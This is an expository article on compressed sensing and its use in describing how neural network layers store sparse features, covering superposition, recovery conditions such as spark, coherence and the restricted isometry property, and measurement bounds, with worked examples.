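# Compressed sensing and neural representations: when sparse features can be recovered from fewer dimensions

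## What is sparse recovery, and how does it describe features in a neural network?

Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Reconstruction is possible when the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and the reconstruction problem is called sparse recovery. The theory developed in imaging and signal processing. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks later adopted it because a network layer seems to pose the same problem. The layer appears to encode far more properties of the input than it has output values, and only a few of those properties are present in any one input.

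### The recovery problem

The subject rests on one equation, y = Ax. Here x is a list of m unknown numbers, y is a list of d known numbers, and A is a table of weights with d rows and m columns. In a scanner, x is the image and each entry of y is one measurement, a weighted sum of the image's entries. In a neural network, y is the activation vector, the list of d values that a layer computes for a given input. The entries of x are then the values of m features, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this text is a question" or "this text is about dogs". Each column of A is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the whole table is the dictionary. Written out by columns, the equation becomes

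y = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ

so a feature with the value 2 adds twice its own direction to the activation vector.

If m is greater than d, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = 0. If x solves y = Ax, then so do x + v, x + 2v and infinitely many other vectors, so knowing y narrows down x but doesn't determine it.

If x is sparse, y can determine it uniquely. Suppose two different k-sparse vectors, meaning vectors with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same y. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and A would map it to zero. So if the dictionary A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, different k-sparse vectors always give different y.

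Even when x is unique, we still need a way to find it. If a layer has m = 1,000,000 features and k = 100 of them are active on a given input, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of active features (the support of x), far too many to try one by one. Compressed sensing replaces this search with basis pursuit, which picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit y. A computer can do this efficiently, and for suitable dictionaries the result is the sparse x.

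### The linear representation hypothesis

For a neural network, y = Ax is an empirical claim. A network computes its activations through many nonlinear steps, and the result need not be a sum with one term per feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that it is such a sum, at least approximately.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples are weak evidence for a general law, and there are known exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists quantities that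 language models encode along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions. It is not known how much of a layer falls outside the hypothesis.

The hypothesis also contains two claims, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates. Linear representation means that the layer stores features linearly, as y = Ax. Linear accessibility means that a linear map can also recover them. Each feature i then has a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with y is within a tolerance ε of xᵢ for every input in some stated set. Earlier writers often treated the two claims as one. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

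The difference shows up once the probe is written out:

bᵢ·y = xᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of xⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference from other active features. Probes can avoid this interference even when feature directions overlap. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" still read both features perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. This works for up to d features. Beyond d, no set of probes can remove all the interference, and linear accessibility can hold only approximately and for restricted inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout to work on every k-sparse input grows almost as fast as the square of k, whereas the number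 needed for basis pursuit grows roughly in proportion to k.

### Superposition and the choice of decoder

Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A definition should also require that the features can be read back, since even a plane contains any number of directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) therefore place two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other direction in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

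Under the overlap condition, neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence of superposition, because the features' directions may still be perpendicular. For example, if two features lie along the two axes of a plane and both directions rotate by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions remain perpendicular, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again. To measure the extent of superposition, Shi and colleagues count the features that a decoder recovers to the stated accuracy and divide by d. Perpendicular directions cannot produce a result above one feature per dimension.

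This count is meaningless until someone names the decoder. The same survey distinguishes four classes.

| Decoder class | How it estimates the features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Multiplies y by a fixed matrix and adds a constant | Linear probe |
| Linear with a pointwise nonlinearity | Does the same, then applies a fixed function to each output separately | ReLU readout (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero) |
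| Sparse optimisation | Solves a new problem for each y, looking for a sparse x that fits | Basis pursuit |
| Unrestricted | Applies any function of y whatever | Limited only by the information that y retains |

The decoders in the first two rows make one pass with the same weights for every input, while those in the third row adapt to each input. The order of the rows is not a strict ranking, because a linear readout can output negative numbers, which a ReLU readout cannot.

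A recovery result also has to state which inputs it covers. A uniform guarantee covers every k-sparse x at once, including the worst combination of active features, while a typical-case guarantee covers a randomly drawn x or A with high probability. The typical-case guarantee can allow many more active features. For a ReLU readout and well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved recovery for nearly all random inputs with up to about d/log m active features, and for all inputs with up to about √d, ignoring constant factors. They also used a looser standard of success than R², requiring only that the decoder identify which features are active.

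### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with m = 2 and d = 1. Two features independently take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them with opposite signs, so y = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(y) and the second as ReLU(−y).

If neither feature is active, y is 0 and both estimates are right. If only the first is active, y is 1, and if only the second is, y is −1; the decoder is right again in both cases. It fails when both are active, because they cancel and y is 0. That happens with probability p² and costs each feature a squared error of 1. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

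R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, at p = 0.01 about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder does no better when the features are rarer. Its best R² is the squared correlation between x₁ and y, which is 1/2 for every p because y has exactly twice the variance of x₁, with the other feature contributing half. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly, so a low score doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

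Sharing is worthwhile only when p is below one third. It gives a total squared error of 2p², compared with p(1 − p) for giving the dimension to one feature and guessing the average for the other.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose three directions of length one lie at 120 degrees to each other. Any two have an inner product of −1/2, and the three add up to zero. The decoder takes the inner product of y with each direction and applies ReLU. If a single feature is active with a positive value t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so recovery is exact for every t. If all three features are active with equal values, y is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

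For this dictionary, the vector v is (1, 1, 1), so adding the same amount to all three features never changes y. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the features. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) gives the same y as a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no value may be negative and at most two colours may be present, each y again corresponds to only one set of values, but this excludes salmon and white, which need all three colours.

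When the first two features are active, each with the value 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU decoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0). This recovers the support of x but not x itself, because the values are halved. Basis pursuit returns the wrong features, because the vector (0, 0, −1) fits the same y with a smaller sum of absolute values (1 instead of 2). If negative values are ruled out, basis pursuit returns the correct (1, 1, 0). Whether recovery from the same three directions succeeds therefore depends on the decoder, the permitted inputs and the kind of error that counts.

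### When the dictionary is unknown

In both examples, A was known. A researcher who examines a trained network has only the activation vectors, and usually estimates A and x with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a large collection of those vectors. Its encoder multiplies y by a learned matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU or a similar function to produce a long list of values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies that list by a second learned matrix to rebuild y. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild y accurately while keeping the list sparse. The list then serves as an estimate of x, and the columns of the second matrix as an estimate of A. As Garg and colleagues observe, the design relies on both halves of the linear representation hypothesis, because the decoder depends on features adding up linearly and the encoder depends on one pass being enough to read them. Rebuilding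 y accurately does not prove that the columns are the original network's features, because different sets of columns can account for the same activations.

### How the theory reached neural networks

The founding papers of compressed sensing date from around 2006. In *Compressed Sensing*, Donoho showed that certain classes of images with m pixels need only on the order of m^(1/4) (log m)^(5/2) measurements. In *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candes and Tao (2006) used a linear program to reconstruct sparse signals from a small number of random measurements. They had earlier studied reconstruction from incomplete frequency data with Justin Romberg in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*.

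Neuroscientists began using the idea within a few years. In 2010 Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, asked how long a network of neurons can remember its past inputs. They treated the network's current state as y and its input history as x, with one entry for each past moment. Earlier work had found that memory for inputs with a bell-curve distribution was limited to about as many time steps as there are neurons. Ganguli and Sompolinsky showed that this limit did not hold for sparse inputs. In one simulation, only 1 percent of inputs were nonzero, and a random matrix stood in for the network's dynamics. The reconstruction contained errors but stayed well correlated with the true history for up to four times as many time steps as there were measurements. Their 2012 review, *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality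 in neuronal information processing and data analysis*, introduced the theory to more neuroscientists.

Klindt and colleagues describe how language researchers came to sparse codes through work on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. In a 2015 study, human judges asked to spot an intruding word succeeded 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with sparse versions.

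Elhage and colleagues made the comparison with compressed sensing explicit in 2022. They trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and rebuild them as ReLU(AᵀAx + b), where Aᵀ is the dictionary with rows and columns exchanged and b is a bias. The networks learned to store more features than the layer has dimensions, but the paper describes several ways their task differs from compressed sensing. A single layer is a much weaker decoder than an optimisation algorithm, so they inferred that the limits of compressed sensing should also cap what their networks can store. The matrix is learned in training and is not guaranteed to have good recovery properties, and it often leaves out some features so that others are easier to recover. The training objective also gives some features more weight than others.

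They also noted that sparsity means different things in the two settings. Compressed sensing fixes the number of active features, while the toy networks fix the probability that each feature is active. For the layer with a million features, a probability of 0.0001 gives 100 active features on average, typically varying by about ten either way. Suppose this layer had 500,000 dimensions and stored its features in pairs with opposite signs, as in the first example. Both features in a given pair would be active together on one input in a hundred million, so at least one pair would fail on about one input in 200. On all other inputs, a ReLU decoder would recover every feature exactly. This is an excellent typical-case result, but the uniform guarantee for the same layout breaks down at k = 2, because the two active features may belong to the same pair. Pairing also saves only half of the dimensions.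 With far fewer than 500,000 dimensions, every direction has to overlap with many others, and recovery depends on how whole groups of columns in A relate to each other.

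## Which properties of a matrix guarantee that a sparse signal can be recovered?

Recovery fails when A maps two different k-sparse vectors to the same activation vector. Their difference v then satisfies Av = 0. Since v has at most 2k nonzero entries, this means that a weighted sum of at most 2k columns of A, the feature directions, is zero. The fewer columns such a sum needs, the fewer features can be active before two different inputs give the same activation vector.

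### Uniqueness and the spark

A set of columns is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Every k-sparse x has its own y exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. When the spark is greater than 2k, no such sum of 2k or fewer columns is zero, so two different k-sparse vectors cannot give the same y. When the spark is 2k or less, some such sum of at most 2k columns is zero. Splitting its terms between the two sides of the equation, with at most k on each side, gives two different k-sparse vectors with the same y.

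The three directions at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three sum to zero. Recovery is therefore guaranteed only when k = 1.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that anyone who finds a solution with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries can stop looking, because every other solution has more. Problems with huge numbers of possible combinations rarely allow such a simple check of the answer.

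The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 columns in d dimensions are linearly dependent. A matrix with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. For such a matrix with d = 4,096, no two vectors x with up to 2,048 active features each give the same activation vector, however large m is. But this guarantee has little practical use. Computing the spark means searching through sets of columns, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest solution. Even when the spark is large, two sparse vectors may give activation vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place, and noise of that size makes them impossible to tell apart.

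The spark condition allows entries of either sign. If feature values can't be negative, two different k-sparse vectors can give the same y only if some weighted sum of the columns cancels with at most k positive and at most k negative weights. The three directions cancel only when all three weights have the same sign, which is more than the two allowed when k = 2, so nonnegative values with two active colours were still recoverable.

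### Basis pursuit

Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that works for every matrix. Basis pursuit solves an easier problem:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₘ| among all x with Ax = y

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably.

A case with one measurement and two unknowns shows why minimising the sum of absolute values tends to give a sparse answer. The solutions of x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 form a line that crosses the axes at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The points with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ c form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As c grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line at a corner, where one of the unknowns is zero, unless the line is parallel to a side. Here the corner is (0, 1). Minimising the sum of squares replaces the diamond with a circle, which has no corners and first touches the line at (0.4,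 0.8), where neither unknown is zero. In more dimensions, the diamond becomes a solid whose corners and edges consist of sparse vectors, and the flat set of solutions tends to touch it there.

Adding up the square roots of the absolute values would give a shape with even sharper points, but the shape also curves inwards, so an algorithm that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

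Basis pursuit is also biased toward longer columns. In the example, the vector (2, 0) is just as sparse as (0, 1), but basis pursuit never returns it, because the second column is twice as long and its coefficient is therefore half as large. Bruckstein and colleagues correct for this by weighting each entry by the length of its column. Scaling all columns to length one has the same effect, and the coherence results below assume that scaling.

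### The null space property

Suppose x is k-sparse with support S. Any other vector that fits y has the form x + v, where Av = 0. Adding v can reduce the sum of absolute values on S by at most the sum of |vᵢ| over S. Outside S, where x is zero, it increases the sum by exactly the sum of |vᵢ| there. So x has the smallest sum if every v is larger outside S than on it. A matrix has the null space property of order k when

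sum of |vᵢ| over S < sum of |vᵢ| outside S

for every nonzero v with Av = 0 and every set S of at most k features.

The condition is also necessary. If some v and S violate it, let x equal v on S and zero elsewhere. Since Av = 0, the rest of v with its signs reversed gives the same y, and its sum of absolute values is no larger, so basis pursuit is not guaranteed to return x. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every k-sparse x if and only if A has the null space property of order k. In the three-direction example, v = (1, 1, 1). The property holds for k = 1 because each entry is smaller than the sum of the other two, but it fails for k = 2 because any two entries add up to more than the third.

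*The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property* (Cahill, Chen and Wang, 2015) emphasises that this criterion depends only on which vectors A maps to zero. Any invertible linear transformation of the activation vectors leaves that set unchanged. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of each of the three directions by ten makes them nearly parallel or nearly opposite, and raises the largest absolute cosine between two of them from 0.5 to 0.99. The solutions of Ax = y stay the same, and so does the output of basis pursuit, provided that there is no noise and we don't rescale the columns afterwards. A measure based on angles can therefore change greatly while recoverability stays the same.

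Checking the null space property is NP-hard, so researchers look for conditions that imply it and are easier to establish.

### Mutual coherence

The simplest such condition uses only pairs of columns. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns. For a million features, computing it takes about 5 × 10¹¹ inner products, which is a lot but feasible. The coherence theorem guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x, and that x is the unique sparsest solution, if

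k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The proof is short. Take any v with Av = 0 and form the inner product of this equation with column aᵢ. The result is vᵢ plus the sum of vⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j, and it equals zero. No inner product exceeds μ in absolute value, so |vᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values. If V is the sum of all of them, then

|vᵢ| ≤ μ(V − |vᵢ|), and therefore |vᵢ| ≤ μV/(1 + μ)

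Any k entries add up to at most kμV/(1 + μ). When k is below the stated limit, this is less than V/2, so the null space property holds. The same inequality shows that a cancelling sum needs at least 1 + 1/μ columns, which gives a lower bound on the spark.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove that orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds under the same condition on k as basis pursuit. This decoder picks the column with the largest absolute inner product with y, subtracts the best fit, and repeats on what remains. If the largest active feature has absolute value t, its column's absolute inner product with y is at least t(1 − μ(k − 1)), and that of any inactive column is at most tμk. When k meets the condition, the first bound is larger, so the first column chosen always belongs to an active feature.

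### The Welch bound

How small can μ be when m is greater than d? The inner products between all pairs of columns form the m-by-m matrix AᵀA, which has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squares of d numbers that add up to m sum to at least m²/d, and this sum equals the sum of the squares of all entries of AᵀA. The diagonal contributes m. The remaining m²/d − m or more is spread over m(m − 1) entries, and the largest square is at least the average. This gives the Welch bound:

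μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

Equality requires every pair of columns to have the same absolute inner product and all d nonzero eigenvalues to be equal. Unit vectors with both properties form an equiangular tight frame. The three directions at 120 degrees are the smallest example with more directions than dimensions, apart from repeated or opposite directions on a line. They have m = 3 and d = 2, so the bound is exactly 1/2.

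If m is far larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, so the coherence theorem guarantees recovery for only about √d/2 active features, even with the best possible arrangement of directions. With d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, it guarantees recovery for at most 32. For random directions, the largest inner product is typically about 0.11, which reduces the guarantee to four or five.

A dictionary with 16 features in six dimensions shows that no theorem based on μ alone can improve the general condition. Each dimension corresponds to one of the six pairs that can be formed from four points, so each point belongs to three pairs and has three dimensions. Each point also has four feature directions, which have the signs (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +) on its three dimensions, with entries of size 1/√3, and zeros on the other dimensions. Any two of the 16 directions have an inner product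 of 1/3 or −1/3, which meets the Welch bound, and the coherence theorem therefore requires k < 2. Uniqueness fails at k = 2 because the four directions of any one point add up to zero, so setting two of them to 1 gives the same y as setting the other two to −1. Bruckstein and colleagues state that matrices meeting the Welch bound have the largest possible spark, d + 1, but this one has a spark of 4 instead of 7.

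The square root also appears in large dictionaries. Tropp, in *The Sparsity Gap*, considers signals built from spikes, which are nonzero at one position, and sine waves. With d of each, m = 2d and μ = 1/√d. A comb of √d evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of √d sine waves. For d = 4,096, this signal has two descriptions with 64 active features each, so no decoder can recover both. For dictionaries made of two such bases, Bruckstein and colleagues report a guarantee for basis pursuit up to about 0.91/μ, or 58 features here, so the worst-case guarantee can't be improved much.

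### The restricted isometry property

To certify more active features, a condition has to consider whole groups of columns. The restricted isometry constant of order s, written δₛ, is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every s-sparse x, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s when this constant is small. Every group of s columns then behaves almost like a set of perpendicular unit vectors. For unit-length columns, δ₂ equals μ, so the property extends coherence from pairs to larger groups.

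If δ₂ₖ is below 1, A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so k-sparse solutions are unique. Unlike the spark, the inequality also limits how close the activation vectors of two different k-sparse vectors can be. If the sparse vectors are a distance of 1 apart, their activation vectors are at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this property to language models, as a condition under which different sparse sets of concepts produce different activations.

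Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x exactly if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The argument shows that A has the null space property. Take v with Av = 0 and sort its entries from largest to smallest in absolute value, in blocks of k. The first two blocks form a 2k-sparse vector, so A preserves most of its length. Since Av = 0, the images of the later blocks must cancel the image of this vector. But RIP makes the images of different blocks nearly perpendicular, so the later blocks can cancel it only if they are large in total. Cahill and colleagues state the resulting bound in terms of absolute values: the k largest sum to at most √2·δ₂ₖ/(1 − δ₂ₖ) times the sum of the rest. This factor is below 1 exactly when δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1.

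Later proofs raised the limit to 0.472 and then to 1/2. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, raised it to 1/√2, or about 0.707, and showed that no larger limit guarantees recovery for every k. If k is large enough, some matrices satisfy the larger limit but basis pursuit still fails to recover some k-sparse vectors. Davies and Gribonval had already constructed failures at 1/√2, according to *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (Cai, Wang and Xu, 2009). Cai and Zhang's limit is the t = 2 case of a more general result, which is that for any t of at least 4/3, the sharp condition at order tk is δ < √((t − 1)/t).

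The 0.707 threshold is sharp in the sense that no weaker condition on δ₂ₖ alone guarantees recovery, but basis pursuit can still succeed when δ₂ₖ is above it. For example, multiplying the activation coordinates by different factors can push δ₂ₖ above any limit without affecting noiseless recovery. Cahill and colleagues proved that such transformations cannot always turn a matrix with the null space property into one with RIP. They constructed matrices that have the null space property but violate the 0.707 condition under every such transformation. RIP is therefore strictly stronger than exact recovery requires.

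### Noise and nearly sparse signals

Activation vectors are unlikely to equal Ax exactly, and many features may have small nonzero values. The recovery theorem survives both complications. Let y = Ax + e, where the error vector e has length at most ε. Basis pursuit now minimises the sum of absolute values among all vectors x̂ for which Ax̂ is within ε of y. Let σ be the sum of the absolute values of all entries of x except the k largest. If δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, Cai and Zhang proved that

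‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂σ/√k

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on δ₂ₖ. At δ₂ₖ = 0.25, they are about 4.9 and 3.8. Suppose that k = 100, the noise has length 0.1, and the values of the weaker features add up to 1. The total error in x is then at most about 0.87. With no noise and no weak features, the bound is zero and recovery is exact.

The constants grow without limit as δ₂ₖ approaches 0.707. At 0.7, C₁ is already about 370, so a matrix that barely meets the condition offers almost no useful protection against noise.

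Coherence gives a stable guarantee too, but for fewer active features. The version that Bruckstein and colleagues present for noisy basis pursuit requires k < (1 + 1/μ)/4. With d = 4,096 and a million features, that allows at most 16 active ones, half as many as without noise.

### Why RIP can certify more features than coherence

The coherence μ is the largest overlap between any two columns. A proof based on coherence has to assume that all the overlaps within a group of s columns reinforce each other, which gives δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ. With d = 4,096 and s = 200, even a coherence of 1/64 gives only δₛ ≤ 3.1, far above the 0.707 limit for guaranteed recovery.

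In a random dictionary, the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. For a typical group of s Gaussian columns, the distortion is about 2√(s/d) + s/d, or 0.49 in this example. RIP has to hold for every group, including the least favourable, which increases the required d by a logarithmic factor. Gaussian matrices satisfy it with high probability for k up to a small constant times d/log(m/k). The number of features guaranteed to be recoverable therefore grows almost in proportion to d, whereas guarantees based on coherence never cover more than about √d.

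The advantage appears only when d is large, because the constant is so small. For a Gaussian matrix with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the standard estimate guarantees recovery of about 10 active features. Coherence guarantees four or five for random directions and could guarantee 32 for an ideal arrangement. At d = 1,000,000, with the same ratio of features to dimensions, the standard estimate guarantees about 2,500, while coherence could guarantee at most about 500.

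RIP is also hard to use on an individual matrix. Cahill and colleagues note that verifying it numerically is NP-hard, as is verifying the null space property. Mathematicians can prove that a random matrix almost certainly has RIP, but that proof doesn't cover a learned dictionary.

### Recovery on typical inputs

All these guarantees are uniform, so one bad combination of features is enough to violate their conditions, even if it never occurs. Suppose a dictionary of a million random directions contains two with an inner product of 0.9. Then μ = 0.9, and the coherence theorem guarantees recovery only for k = 1. δ₂ is also 0.9, so the 0.707 condition fails for every k. But if 100 active features are chosen at random, the chance that they include either of these two is about 1 in 5,000. On all other inputs, the pair makes little difference to recovery. A few closely related features in a trained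 network could also make these conditions fail, even if recovery works on most inputs.

Even the null space property, which is exact for uniform recovery, asks for more than a particular input needs. For a fixed x with support S, basis pursuit succeeds exactly when every nonzero v with Av = 0 satisfies

|sum of sign(xᵢ)vᵢ over S| < sum of |vᵢ| outside S

Entries of v can now cancel on the left side. For the three directions at 120 degrees, v = (1, 1, 1), and the uniform test fails for k = 2. But if the two active features have opposite signs, the left side is zero and the right side is one, so basis pursuit recovers (1, −1, 0). It still fails on (1, 1, 0). If the signs are random, it succeeds on half of all inputs with two active features.

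Uniqueness has the same gap between worst and typical cases. The comb is a problem because it is both a combination of 64 spikes and a combination of 64 sine waves. A random combination of the same spikes is almost never a combination of those sine waves. Tropp uses this kind of argument for dictionaries whose coherence is at most a small constant divided by log m and for which the d nonzero eigenvalues of AᵀA are equal. If the support and values of x are random, x is almost certainly the sparsest solution for k up to a constant times d/log m. For large d, this limit is far above √d, and the coherence can be much larger than the Welch bound.

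Tropp's result concerns uniqueness and does not show that an efficient decoder finds x. Bruckstein and colleagues tested two efficient decoders, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit, on a Gaussian matrix with d = 100 and m = 200. They chose supports at random, drew the nonzero values from a normal distribution, and ran 100 trials for each k. The matrix's coherence was 0.424, so the coherence theorem covered only k = 1, while the spark guaranteed uniqueness up to k = 50. Both decoders recovered x up to about k = 26. For larger k, orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat better, but this advantage disappears when the nonzero values are all 1 or −1. Whether basis pursuit succeeds doesn't depend on the sizes of the nonzero values, because the condition for a fixed x involves only their positions and signs.

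## Why does recovery need about k log(m/k) measurements?

Gaussian matrices have the restricted isometry property for k up to a small constant times d/log(m/k), so a number of dimensions d proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover any k active features out of m. If the decoder must also tolerate noise or weak features in every position, no other matrix can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

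The logarithm comes from the number of possible supports, which are the sets of k active features out of m. That number lies between (m/k)ᵏ and (em/k)ᵏ, so its natural logarithm lies between k ln(m/k) and k ln(m/k) + k. For a layer with a million features and 100 active ones, these limits on the logarithm are 921 and 1,021, and the exact value is 1,018. Specifying one of the 10⁴⁴² supports therefore takes about 1,468 bits.

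### The upper bound for a Gaussian matrix

Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, start with a single vector and extend the result to all sparse vectors. Let the entries of A be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and fix a vector x of length 1. Each coordinate of Ax is then also Gaussian with variance 1/d, so ‖Ax‖² is the average of d squared standard Gaussian numbers. Its mean is 1, and large deviations are very rare:

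probability that ‖Ax‖² differs from 1 by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−d(ε²/4 − ε³/6))

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.15, this is about two in a billion.

Now fix a support of k features. The vectors with that support fill a k-dimensional space, which contains infinitely many vectors of length 1, so we can't simply add up their failure probabilities. But a finite set of them, called a net, comes within δ/4 of all the others, and (12/δ)ᵏ points are enough for this. Suppose that A changes the squared length of every point in the net by at most δ/2. Let D be the largest fraction by which A lengthens any vector with this support. Each unit vector is a net point plus a remainder of length at most δ/4, and A stretches that remainder to at most (1 + D)δ/4. Therefore

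D ≤ δ/2 + (1 + D)δ/4

which gives D ≤ δ. A similar argument shows that A shortens no vector by more than a fraction δ.

The last step is to cover all supports. The probability that A fails on at least one net point of at least one support is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

2 (em/k)ᵏ (12/δ)ᵏ exp(−cd), where c = δ²/16 − δ³/48

This bound is tiny once cd is clearly larger than k ln(em/k) + k ln(12/δ). For a fixed δ, the net adds only a constant multiple of k. The factor ln(m/k) comes entirely from the number of supports, so it would shrink if fewer supports were possible.

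The only property of Gaussian numbers the proof uses is the first inequality, which also holds when the entries are independent and equally likely to be 1/√d or −1/√d. Matrices with less independent randomness are harder to analyse. An early proof by Candes and Tao needed on the order of k log⁶ m randomly selected frequency measurements, according to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010).

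### Why 2k measurements can be enough

If the values in y are exact real numbers, the number of measurements needed has no logarithmic factor. A Gaussian matrix has the largest possible spark, d + 1, so 2k dimensions are enough to give every k-sparse x its own y, and no matrix can do it with fewer. A decoder could recover 100 active features from 200 dimensions by trying every support until one fits exactly, whether there are a million features or a trillion. If someone fixes x first and then draws the matrix at random, even k + 1 dimensions determine x with probability 1.

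Some matrices make the exhaustive search unnecessary. Suppose the features are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, y₁ is the sum of their values, and y₂ is the sum of each value times its feature's number. If only feature 374,912 is active and its value is 2, then y = (2, 749,824), and dividing y₂ by y₁ gives the feature's number. Foucart's *Flavors of Compressive Sensing* describes an extension to k active features called Prony's method, which uses the first 2k Fourier coefficients of x. The decoder looks for a polynomial of degree k that is zero at exactly the active positions. The product of x and this polynomial is zero everywhere, which gives k linear equations for the polynomial's k unknown coefficients. Solving them gives the active positions, which the decoder then uses to compute the values.

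The two-measurement example also shows why such schemes are fragile. Dividing the feature numbers by a million makes the two measurements similar in size, so y = (2, 0.749824). The next feature with the same value would give y₂ = 0.749826, so an error of slightly more than 0.000001 in y₂ is enough to make the decoder choose the wrong feature. To identify one feature in a million, the decoder must know the ratio y₂/y₁ to about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 binary digits. The scheme saves measurements by storing the feature's position in the digits of a single number. Prony's method also fails if y contains errors or if the inactive features are not exactly zero.

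### The lower bound for stable recovery

Suppose a decoder recovers every k-sparse x to within C‖e‖ when y = Ax + e. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that any such decoder, however impractical, requires a matrix A that keeps different sparse vectors apart. Take two k-sparse vectors x and x′, and let y be the midpoint between Ax and Ax′. Either vector could have produced y with an error of size ‖Ax − Ax′‖/2. The decoder's output must therefore be within (C/2)‖Ax − Ax′‖ of both x and x′, so x and x′ are at most C‖Ax − Ax′‖ apart. This means that two very different sparse vectors can't have nearly equal activation vectors. Since a bounded region of d-dimensional space has room for only so many well-separated points, this limits how many sparse vectors the layer can distinguish.

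Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, used this kind of crowding to prove that d must be at least a constant times k log(m/k). They placed the disturbance in x instead of y. Their decoder must return an x̂ whose absolute errors add up to at most Cσ, where σ is again the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries of x.

Suppose C = 2, k = 100 and m = 1,000,000. A standard result from coding theory guarantees a collection of more than 10¹⁶⁹ vectors that each have exactly 100 ones and zeros elsewhere, such that any two differ in at least 100 positions. Each of these vectors is the centre of a ball, which contains every vector whose entries differ from the centre's by a total of at most 100/7, or about 14.3, in absolute value. Given the activation vector of any point in a ball, the decoder must return an answer within 3 × 14.3 ≈ 43 of the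 ball's centre. The centres are at least 100 apart, so no answer can be that close to two of them. The images of the balls under A therefore can't overlap.

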